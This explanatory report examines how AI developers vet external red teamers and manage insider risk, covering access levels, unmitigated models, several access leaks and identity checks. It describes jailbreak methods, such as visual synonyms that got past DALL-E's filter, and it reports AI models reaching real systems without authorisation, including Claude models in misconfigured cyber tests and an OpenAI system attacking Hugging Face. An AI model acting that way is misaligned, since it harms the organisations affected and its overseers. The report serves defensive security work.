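# Vetting AI Red Teamers and Managing Insider Risk

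## Who tests unreleased AI models and why they have to be trusted

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it long before AI developers did. The work goes beyond breaking in when the system is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Testers look for harmful answers, unforeseen behaviour, and dangerous abilities such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Many also try to jailbreak the model by finding an input that makes it give answers its safeguards should block.

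OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how a red teaming campaign runs. The developer chooses the testers, decides which version of the model they test, and gives them an interface and instructions. Afterwards, the developer's staff sort the findings and turn the useful ones into automated tests they can rerun on later models. Much of this happens before release, while a finding can still change what the public gets.

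Developers' in-house red teams know the model best, but they share the blind spots of the people who built it, and no company employs a specialist in everything its model can discuss. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what red teaming has found. GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its filter on sexual content with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look similar. Working scientists judged how well the o1 models could write biological protocols. In September 2026, OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor partly on external attempts to break it.

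Outside testers are also independent. A developer has an interest in how its own model is graded, so governments and customers give more weight to an outsider's verdict. But this independence means that the developer cannot supervise them as it supervises staff, and sometimes it did not choose them.

### Kinds of tester and who can vet them

Who can vet a tester depends largely on who selects and employs them. A company can ask an expert it hires directly for a passport and references, but it can't readily demand the personnel file of another organization's employee.

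| Tester | Who selects the person | Who employs or pays them | Who is best placed to vet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual expert | The developer | The developer pays for the project; the main employer is often a university or another firm | The developer |
| Member of a developer's network | The developer, from applicants | The developer, project by project | The developer, on joining and before each project |
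| Contractor from a staffing firm | The staffing firm | The staffing firm | The staffing firm, to whatever standard the contract sets |
| Bounty participant | The developer, from invitations and applications | No employer; the developer pays a reward for success | The developer, before it opens the platform |
| Staff of an evaluation organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, under conditions the developer can negotiate |
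| Staff of a government institute | The institute | The state | The state |

AI companies recruit some individual experts for their specialist knowledge. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company calls this "probing" and reserves "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards. The distinction matters little for trust, because both give outsiders access to an unreleased model.

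A network saves the developer from recruiting new testers for every launch. OpenAI opened one to applicants in 2023, paid members for their time and bound them with non-disclosure agreements. Its selection criteria included expertise in a relevant field, varied backgrounds and "no conflicts of interest"; the published list, which OpenAI presented as partial, did not include identity or background checks. A member might work as little as five hours in a year, and their employer or debts may change between approval and a later assignment. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a newer arrangement of this sort, Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. A partner university may well choose its own participants, in which case the developer no longer vets individuals.

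Staffing firms supply people in larger numbers, for work such as writing hostile prompts or grading answers. The developer may never learn their names. It relies on the checks its contract requires and on the firm's own security practices, which can fail. A company under contract to Anthropic once left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning work open to anyone with the link.

Bounty participants are not employed to do the testing and earn nothing unless they succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. OpenAI reviewed new applicants and also invited people from a list it had already vetted. The non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. It had to be broad because a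 malicious person would want the winning prompt.

Independent evaluation organisations do the most extensive testing. The developer chooses the organisation, which then chooses the individual testers. These organisations include METR, which measures how much work an AI can do by itself, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, a cybersecurity specialist formerly called Pattern Labs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named all three among its testers and said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as launch candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

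Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, vet their staff under government rules, and developers have little say in who tests their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless given both institutes details of how their safeguards work and which weaknesses the companies already knew about.

Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have begun working inside AI developers. The change followed an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues for giving independent evaluators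 employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, and says this can be combined with stronger security controls.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors and includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's team will spend six weeks there, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

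Critics quickly pointed out that this was far less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Restrictions like these can substitute for trust in the individual, but Von Arx's complaint is about what assessors lose, since employees are the people who tell them what they have missed.

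### Access levels and unmitigated models

Testers differ in how much of the model they can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

At AL1, or black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the model's outputs. A chemist who questions the model in a chat window has AL1 access, even if the developer also shows the model's written reasoning.

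AL2, or grey-box access, gives partial access to a model's inner workings. A security researcher might fine-tune the model (train it further on data the researcher chooses) to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The researcher might also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

AL3 is white-box access. A tester could read and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted this on a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), later work for the defence think tank RUSI, explicitly places the weights at this level. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and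 anyone who copies them can run it without the developer. Testers can inspect them without taking a copy, since much white-box work can be done through an interface or on site while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The levels rank the depth of a tester's access, not how dangerous that access is. A developer can switch off its safety filters, or supply a version of the model that never refuses, and the tester's access is still only AL1. A programme that based its checks only on access level would therefore give its lightest check to a chemist who can chat with a model that never refuses.

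Developers give testers models without safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines to plan an attack, the tester learns that the safeguard held on that attempt, but not whether the model could have produced a good plan. The developer wants to know this because someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past the safeguard. Organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards.

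An unmitigated model is either an early snapshot, taken before safety training, or a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early snapshots are awkward to use and can understate what the finished model will be able to do. A helpful-only model usually gives the better measurement, but it is also the version a malicious tester would choose.

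Not every test needs a model with its safeguards removed. Testers looking for holes in the safeguards have to leave them on, and OpenAI says it provides production-ready versions by default and gives further access only when an evaluation requires it. However, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators unmitigated versions where appropriate.

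### Insider risk

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm through it. Testers invited from outside the developer still count as insiders because they have this access, and a working login puts them past the defences that keep strangers out.

A tester might deliberately misuse their access, for example by selling a jailbreak or lending the login to a friend. Charnock and colleagues describe a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, though they consider this kind of misuse an extreme case.

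A careless tester can expose sensitive material without meaning any harm, for example by saving transcripts in a shared folder or pasting a hazardous answer into another company's chatbot to check it. Someone who evaluates models for several developers may carry know-how from one to the next without noticing.

The remaining form is coercion or deception, where a hostile outsider uses a tester who would not otherwise choose to do harm. The outsider may threaten the tester's relative, exploit a debt, or steal a password with a convincing email.

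Hurel and colleagues make a similar distinction between adversarial exploitation and unintentional compromise, and they say that stolen credentials can make every other risk worse. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose few incidents, so outsiders cannot tell which form is most common among AI testers.

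Different forms of insider risk call for different defences. A background check mainly addresses deliberate wrongdoing. It does not prevent carelessness, and a foreign intelligence service may prefer a target with a clean record. Non-disclosure agreements, which OpenAI requires of its third-party assessors, are also limited because they restrain only people who have something to lose and know they are breaking them. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, the duty of confidence lapses after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, although instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could still be dangerous after that.

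### Competence, honesty and security

OpenAI used the phrase "trusted and experienced experts" in its 2023 call for people to join its red teaming network, and it invited "trusted bio red-teamers" to its 2026 bounty. Outsiders cannot tell from either phrase whether OpenAI had checked these people's skill, their character or the security of their laptops. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

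Competence is the ability to find what is wrong with the model, and the evidence for it includes publications, past findings and performance on a trial task. Honesty means that the tester will report what they find and not misuse it, and the evidence is references, financial ties and past conduct. Security depends on whether someone else could get in through the tester's computer or accounts. A tester can have two of these qualities without the third. For example, a skilled and honest tester may use a laptop infected with malware, and a spy may be well qualified and have a secure computer.

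To some extent, the expertise that makes someone a competent tester also makes them a greater risk. OpenAI has noted that as models improve, people need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The suitable testers for a biology evaluation are therefore increasingly the few people who could act on a hazardous answer. These experts may gain less from the model than a novice would, because they already know much of what it can tell them, but they also need less help to do harm. Requiring better credentials will not screen out this risk, and may raise the share of testers who could act on a hazardous answer.

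A programme therefore has to start by working out what access the test requires and what a tester could do with it. It can then confirm the applicant's identity, check their background and conflicts of interest as closely as the possible harm warrants, and decide how to limit, monitor and end their access. At each step, it also has to decide how many good testers it is willing to lose by making the check stricter.

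## What a tester could leak or learn

How closely a developer should check a tester depends on how much damage that person could do. A tester who spends an afternoon with a nearly finished chatbot could do little that the public won't be able to do a month later, but one who spends three months questioning a model that never refuses could do much more. A single standard for both will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

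A tester could leak the model's weights, let other people use the running model, disclose an attack technique or another confidential finding, or learn how to do something dangerous. These four losses differ in the access they require, who might be tempted to cause them, and whether the developer can repair the damage afterwards.

### The weights

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or cut off access by closing an account. The holder can train the refusals out of the model and pass it on. Hurel and colleagues, in their RUSI study of outside access, expect attempts to steal weights to come mainly from states and competitors. Criminals can use weights too. The maker of WormGPT, a 2023 chatbot for phishing and malware, built it on GPT-J, an openly published model, and claimed to have trained it further on malicious data. A thief could do the same with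 the weights of a more capable model.

Copying the weights directly requires AL3 access that lets the files leave the developer's servers, which few testers have. A tester who can only send prompts can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, by collecting a very large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the ordinary customer interface. The imitation is imperfect and takes a conspicuous number of queries, so a biologist with a few hundred prompts is unlikely to attempt it. A contractor with a high quota could do it more easily, especially with the raw reasoning or word probabilities that some AL2 testers receive.

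Some testers also learn how the developer built the model. Knowledge of training methods, data and infrastructure helps a rival build a similar one, and the developer can't take that knowledge back either. Hurel and colleagues give the example of an employee, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres. Evaluators who work inside a developer have more access to this sort of information than a chemist who tests the model through a chat window.

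### Use of the running model

A tester with any working login can let someone else use a model. The developer can usually end this by cancelling the login, and can switch off the model for everyone if necessary. Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer in June 2026 after the US government told it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A developer can't switch off copied weights. Even with a login, the developer has to notice the intruder before cancelling it, and cancelling it doesn't undo what the intruder has already done.

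Hobbyists who like to try things early, criminals, and intelligence services all want this kind of access. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who told the news site Semafor that the June order came partly from suspicions about a China-linked group using Mythos 5, one of those two models. Nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion or connected it to a tester.

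A model can also do harm while a tester is running it, even if the tester gives no one else access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by one evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them online. They also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts and the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Checking the partner's honesty beforehand would not have helped, but checking whether it could keep a dangerous test isolated would have been useful.

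### Attack techniques and other findings

A jailbreak is text, so a tester with AL1 access can find one and send it to a thousand people for free. Criminals and state-backed groups would want it, as would the many hobbyists who collect jailbreaks. The loss is partly reversible. Hurel and colleagues point out that a jailbreak doesn't change the model and that its effect ends with the session. The developer still has to discover the technique and block it, and the same technique may work on a competitor's model.

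A leaked technique matters more when the safeguards it defeats are strong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices several commercial models from 2025 and found that 89.6% of the novices gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This measure is loose because it counts people who did not complain, but if it is roughly right, a secret jailbreak for those models would have added little. A universal jailbreak for a well-defended model matters far more. OpenAI offered $25,000 in its biology bounty, which is a rough guide to what an honest finder could earn for one, and a malicious buyer might pay more.

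Testers also learn which attacks failed, which nearly worked and what the developer is worried about. Leaking this would help an attacker choose where to start. A competitor would be more interested in what the model can do and when it will come out. That information loses most of its commercial value at launch, when the developer publishes its own account of the model's abilities, but details of a weakness stay useful to attackers until someone fixes it.

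### Mythos Preview, April 2026

The best-documented case of unauthorised use of a tester's access involves Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the company offered the preview to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large firms, and to about 40 more organisations, to help them secure their own systems.

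Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search unsecured websites for details companies have left there. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how they got in. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software because of contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. They knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits and manages people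 for AI training work.

The group told Bloomberg it wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. It had regularly used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided cybersecurity prompts, hoping Anthropic would not notice. It also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Nearly all of this comes from one unnamed person. According to VKTR, that person was the contractor whose access the group had used, who had good reason to describe the episode as harmless. Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but much weaker evidence of what it had done over the previous two weeks. Later articles, including Fortune's (2026) and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, drew on Bloomberg's story and do not confirm it independently.

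Anthropic said in a statement that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm the guessed location, the group's restraint or the claim about other models. In June, AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026) reported that the group had access for two weeks before it was cut off. That fits the dates, but the article is a brief summary of a story in The Verge and is weak evidence. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

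If Bloomberg's account is right, a contractor shared their legitimate access, and a permission meant for evaluating some models also covered one the contractor should not have been able to use. An identity check would not have helped, because the contractor was a real person with a real job. A criminal records check would probably have found nothing. A vendor that asked about outside activities might have learned of the Discord channel, though people who join such channels often use pseudonyms and might not mention it. A separate permission for each model was the dependable fix, because it limits access regardless of the tester's character.

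Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, made much the same point to SiliconANGLE, saying that the controlled release had failed at "its weakest link". Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software thought Anthropic's publicity had also contributed, by in effect challenging outsiders to get in. A developer that advertises a model as too dangerous to release should expect people who want access to take more interest in its testers.

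### Two earlier leaks

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within days the complete model was on BitTorrent, where users pass files directly between their own computers, so Meta had no central copy to take down. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the release and its lack of restrictions. The uploader's identity and motive are not publicly known.

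Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, a category in which they recognise no hostile actor. The label fits Meta, which did not mean to publish the model, but somebody chose to upload it. Better file handling prevents accidents, but a deliberate upload by an approved researcher raises the question of whom Meta had approved. Even so, a stricter approval process would have been a weak defence. Confirming each applicant's identity and university post would have kept out impostors and might have deterred some leakers, especially if every researcher had received a traceable copy. It could not have guaranteed that every recipient would keep the model private, and a single upload was enough to leak it. Keeping the weights on Meta's servers would have prevented the leak.

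In November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, leaked access to it in protest. OpenAI had given a few hundred artists early access, and some of them put up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos with it. They also published an open letter accusing the company of using artists as unpaid testers and as publicity. OpenAI suspended the early access programme within hours. The protesters were who they said they were and had probably never stolen anything. Their grievance came from the programme itself, so no check before admission could have found it. Paying the artists, or listening when they complained, might have done more to prevent the leak than any search of records.

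The three groups had little in common apart from valid access somewhere in the chain. The Mythos group reportedly acted out of curiosity and the Sora artists out of anger, while the motive of the person who released LLaMA is unknown. None of them is known to have worked for a foreign state or a criminal gang, the adversaries security planners usually have in mind. The harm depended far more on what the testers held than on why they acted. OpenAI ended its leak the same day, and the Mythos group apparently lost its access after about two weeks, but Meta never got its weights back.

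### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Three incidents are too few to show a developer how each form of access could go wrong, so Hurel and colleagues used expert judgement to build a table they call the Access–Risk Matrix. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025, revised the matrix between sessions, and sent drafts to participants and other specialists for comment early in 2026. The experts included engineers, evaluators and policy specialists, some from AI developers. Google supported the project, and the paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's.

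The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the threat, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Among the risks, capability reconstruction is learning enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation is altering the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour. Access persistence is a login that still works after the authorised period. Weaponisation, which the paper treats as an outcome of the other risks, is using the model's abilities to do real harm.

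| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
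| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, ranks as the most dangerous. A jailbreak affects one conversation, but someone who can retrain the model can leave something in it that affects every later user. The danger is smaller if the developer gives the tester a separate copy and never deploys it. Query access is among the lowest-rated types overall, but it is still rated "high" for jailbreaks and, because of distillation, "medium" for theft. Hurel and colleagues conclude that no form of access is free of risk, which is a reason to vet even testers who only type prompts.

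The matrix has large gaps as a guide to vetting. It rates how much a type of access contributes to a threat but not how bad the result would be, so a tester querying a mediocre model falls in the same row as one querying an expert virology assistant. Like the three access levels, it also doesn't account for whether the safeguards are on. A tester with a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak, so the "high" rating for jailbreaks loses its meaning, and the "medium" for weaponisation starts to look too low.

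The ratings are also opinions. Each cell has a single grade that doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, and many of the examples behind the categories come from ordinary cybercrime rather than outside testing. Hurel and colleagues call the grades indicative and open to revision, and they ask developers and evaluators to collect incident data. They limited their work to closed models and non-government evaluators. A developer can reasonably use the matrix as a checklist of things to ask about, but shouldn't treat the sum of the grades as a measure of danger.

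### What the tester learns

A tester needs no special access to gain knowledge beyond a model that answers, and no one can make the tester forget it. A non-disclosure agreement forbids telling others but doesn't restrict what the tester does alone. The person most likely to want the knowledge is a tester with bad intentions, or someone able to recruit or threaten a tester.

Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. An expert can gain more uplift than a novice on a project with several steps, although the usual view, which is partly right, is that experts gain less because they already know more. Suppose a harmful project has five steps that must all succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the others. If a model raises a novice's chance at each step from 30% to 40%, the novice's chance of finishing the project rises from about 0.2% (0.3⁵)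 to 1%. If it raises an expert's chance at each step from 80% to 90%, the expert's chance of finishing rises from 33% to 59%. Although the novice's chance grows fourfold and the expert's less than doubles, the expert gains 26 percentage points while the novice will still almost certainly fail.

The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows why releasing a model and admitting a tester require different calculations. A release reaches millions of novices, so a small improvement for each could matter. A developer admitting one expert should consider how likely that person is to succeed after the testing, regardless of how much the model contributed.

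Experts may also gain more from a model than is usually assumed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that trained people use a model better because they ask sharper questions and recognise wrong answers. On one molecular biology benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, models working alone scored 0.49 and human experts scored 0.33, so the experts had something to learn from the models.

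#### Two trials with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the larger trial, in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers (programs that block hazardous exchanges) turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on one task, growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have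 missed a real effect.

Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger gain, but on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 0.28, novices without it scored 0.05, and human experts scored 0.22. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices.

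The results most likely differ because laboratory work requires practical skill as well as correct answers. Participants in both groups of the Massachusetts trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, both studies used models from 2025, and the unreleased models that testers handle now are far more capable, so a developer can't infer from these results how much a tester would gain today.

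The novices in the paper by Zhang and colleagues included expert red teamers, who were skilled at getting answers out of models but untrained in biology. A developer that sorts testers into dangerous experts and harmless generalists would class these red teamers as harmless, even though they have as much room to improve as other novices and know how to get past safeguards.

#### One answer and three months of answers

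A single hazardous output may be wrong, and the reader may not understand it or know what to do when something fails. A tester with repeated access can report the failure to the model, ask what went wrong and try again. A model without safety mitigations will not refuse to continue, even when the purpose becomes obvious. On the public product, a long run of such questions might lead the developer to suspend the account. In a biology evaluation, however, asking them is the tester's job, so a tester working on a private project would look much like one doing the assignment thoroughly.

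The evidence that more time with a model helps is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that scores with AI rose over a session on most of the tests, while scores without it hardly changed. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Extra hours probably help most when the person knows what to ask and can try the advice between sessions. A developer estimating exposure should therefore count the tester's hours and ask whether the tester can use a laboratory between sessions.

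#### Screening, and what participants could keep

Both trials screened people mainly to make sure they were novices. Hong and colleagues recruited through universities, social media and community events around Boston. Participants had to be adults with adequate English, be available for all eight weeks, and have no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers excluded anyone who could not complete the biosafety training or would not accept the study's rules. These criteria select for inexperience and cooperation, and a patient person with bad intentions could meet all of them. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds to confirm they were novices.

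The Massachusetts trial was much stricter about what people could do with the models. Participants could use them only on the study's devices during supervised hours, with email and messaging blocked, and the researchers kept the chat logs and search histories. The rules also forbade studying the subject at home. Hong and colleagues imposed these restrictions to keep the comparison between the groups fair, but they would also have made it hard to take a transcript home or share it. Zhang and colleagues logged every call to a model on their platform, mainly to catch cheating, and had each participant keep notes in a new online document for each task. Neither arrangement could stop people from leaving with what they remembered, and those in the laboratory trial had also had eight weeks of practice.

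#### Stand-in tasks

Organisers can give testers less to remember by using a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. The Massachusetts trial used a type of virus that is not known to cause disease and that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Participants worked on separate steps and never joined them into one process. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials. A participant who did well would have learned some general laboratory skills that many university courses also teach, but nothing specific about a pathogen.

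Using stand-ins makes the results harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that success at separate, simplified tasks does not show that a person could carry out a whole project. A developer that wants to know whether its model can help with a particular danger may eventually have to ask about that danger, and then it matters more how many people see the answers and who they are. Stand-ins can also fail. The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described were supposed to give the models imitation targets, but a configuration error exposed real ones.

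#### Known misuse

No tester in the Mythos, LLaMA and Sora leaks is publicly known to have used hazardous knowledge from testing to hurt anyone. The same is true of the examples that Hurel and colleagues collected; the criminal they describe using Claude for ransomware was not a tester. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that misuse has never happened. No general system exists for reporting such incidents, and a tester who uses the knowledge a year later leaves no login record. Model leaks tend to become news, but a tester who learned something and kept quiet might never be discovered. Developers therefore can't base a vetting standard on an observed rate of misuse and have to base it on what a tester could do.

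### Sizing the risk of one tester

A developer can make that estimate before it knows whether the applicant is honest. It needs to know which model the person will use and with which safeguards, how long and from where they will use it, and what skills and equipment they already have. It should count everything the person's login gives access to, since the Mythos contractor reportedly accessed a model outside the assignment.

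A virologist who questions a helpful-only model from a university office for three months can't reach the weights, and the developer can cancel the login. The serious risk is that the virologist learns something dangerous and has a laboratory in which to use it. This justifies vetting the person closely and redesigning the test to use harmless stand-ins wherever they are adequate. A researcher who studies the model's activations in a locked room at the developer's office may have no biological skill. The worst loss in that case is the weights, which the room and the servers protect better than reference checks can. The remaining worry is that a state or competitor has leverage over the researcher.

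If an illustrator tests a video generator two weeks before launch, the worst case is probably a few hours of unauthorised use and an embarrassing headline. Confirming the illustrator's name, limiting the number of videos and paying fairly would address most of that risk. Putting the illustrator through the virologist's checks would cost the developer money and might drive the illustrator away, and those checks would not have screened out the Sora protesters.

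## Confirming who a tester is

An estimate of what a tester could do is of little use if someone else does the testing. Identity proofing means establishing that an applicant is a real person and the one they claim to be, and AI developers often pay a specialist company to do it. A common standard for this is SP 800-63-4, the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote them for federal online services and they don't bind AI developers, but they divide identity proofing into steps, and a developer can ask how well its supplier performs each one.

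### From a document to a login

The applicant first supplies evidence, which NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sorts into three grades. An employee card with a photograph is "fair" evidence, and a driving licence normally counts as "strong". "Superior" evidence carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does, so software can confirm who issued it.

The checker then checks that the evidence is genuine. A scanner or a trained person inspects the document's security features, and the checker compares the applicant's details, including at least one government-issued number, with a reliable outside source. These steps expose an invented person but not a thief with a stolen licence, because the details on the licence are true.

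The next step is to match the evidence to the applicant, usually by comparing the photograph on the document with a selfie or live video. An impostor may hold a picture or mask up to the camera, or feed faked video directly into the software, and NIST calls for defences against both. A face match isn't always necessary. At the lowest level, applicants can instead return a code sent to their phone. At the middle level, they can return a code posted to a verified home address, although NIST warns that relatives and close associates could intercept it.

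Finally, the checker ties an account to the person by registering a way of logging in, such as a phone or a physical security key. The checker also sends a notice to a verified address so that a victim of identity theft can object.

NIST combines these steps into three identity assurance levels (IALs):

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece, fair or better | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
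| Match to the person | Returned code, small bank payment, login to a related account, or face comparison | A narrower choice of similar methods, depending on the evidence | Comparison of the face or another physical trait |
| Setting | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent present or on video |
| First login device | Enrolled remotely, posted, or handed over | Same as IAL1 | Enrolled in person, or after a second physical match |

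IAL1 mainly stops people from using a made-up name. IAL2 makes it harder to use someone else's name. A service can meet IAL2 without comparing faces, so a developer that wants a face match has to ask for one. IAL3 requires the applicant to go to a room or kiosk that the service controls. There, the service takes a fingerprint, face image or similar sample, checks for putty or glue, and keeps the sample to recognise the person later.

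An illustrator who tries a video generator shortly before launch probably needs no more than IAL1. IAL2 with a face match would suit a virologist who questions a model that never refuses. IAL3 is inconvenient and expensive, but reasonable for the few outsiders who could reach a model's weights.

### What a confirmed identity proves

A successful identity check shows that a particular person held the right documents and took part at a particular time. The developer can then search the right person's records, find the tester if it needs to enforce a non-disclosure agreement, and recognise a banned tester who returns with a new email address. Testers who know this may be less inclined to misuse their access.

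An identity check doesn't show that a tester is skilled or well-intentioned. NIST requires the agents who attend a session to recognise signs of coercion, but they can't detect a threat made a month later. The check also can't show who uses the account afterwards. Some capable testers work under pseudonyms and will refuse to take part, so requiring the check reduces the pool of applicants.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and similar schemes

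The most detailed identity rules that AI companies publish are for customers who want help with cybersecurity. The same request can come from someone defending a network or someone attacking it, so the companies relax their safeguards only for people and organisations they have approved.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that objective identity checks are fairer than having its staff decide who deserves access. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue covers work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Red covers authorised attacks on computer systems. Despite its name, Red is for testing software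 and networks, not for finding flaws in OpenAI's models.

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must show a government identity document and pass "know your customer" checks like a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, an identity-checking company, runs the process.

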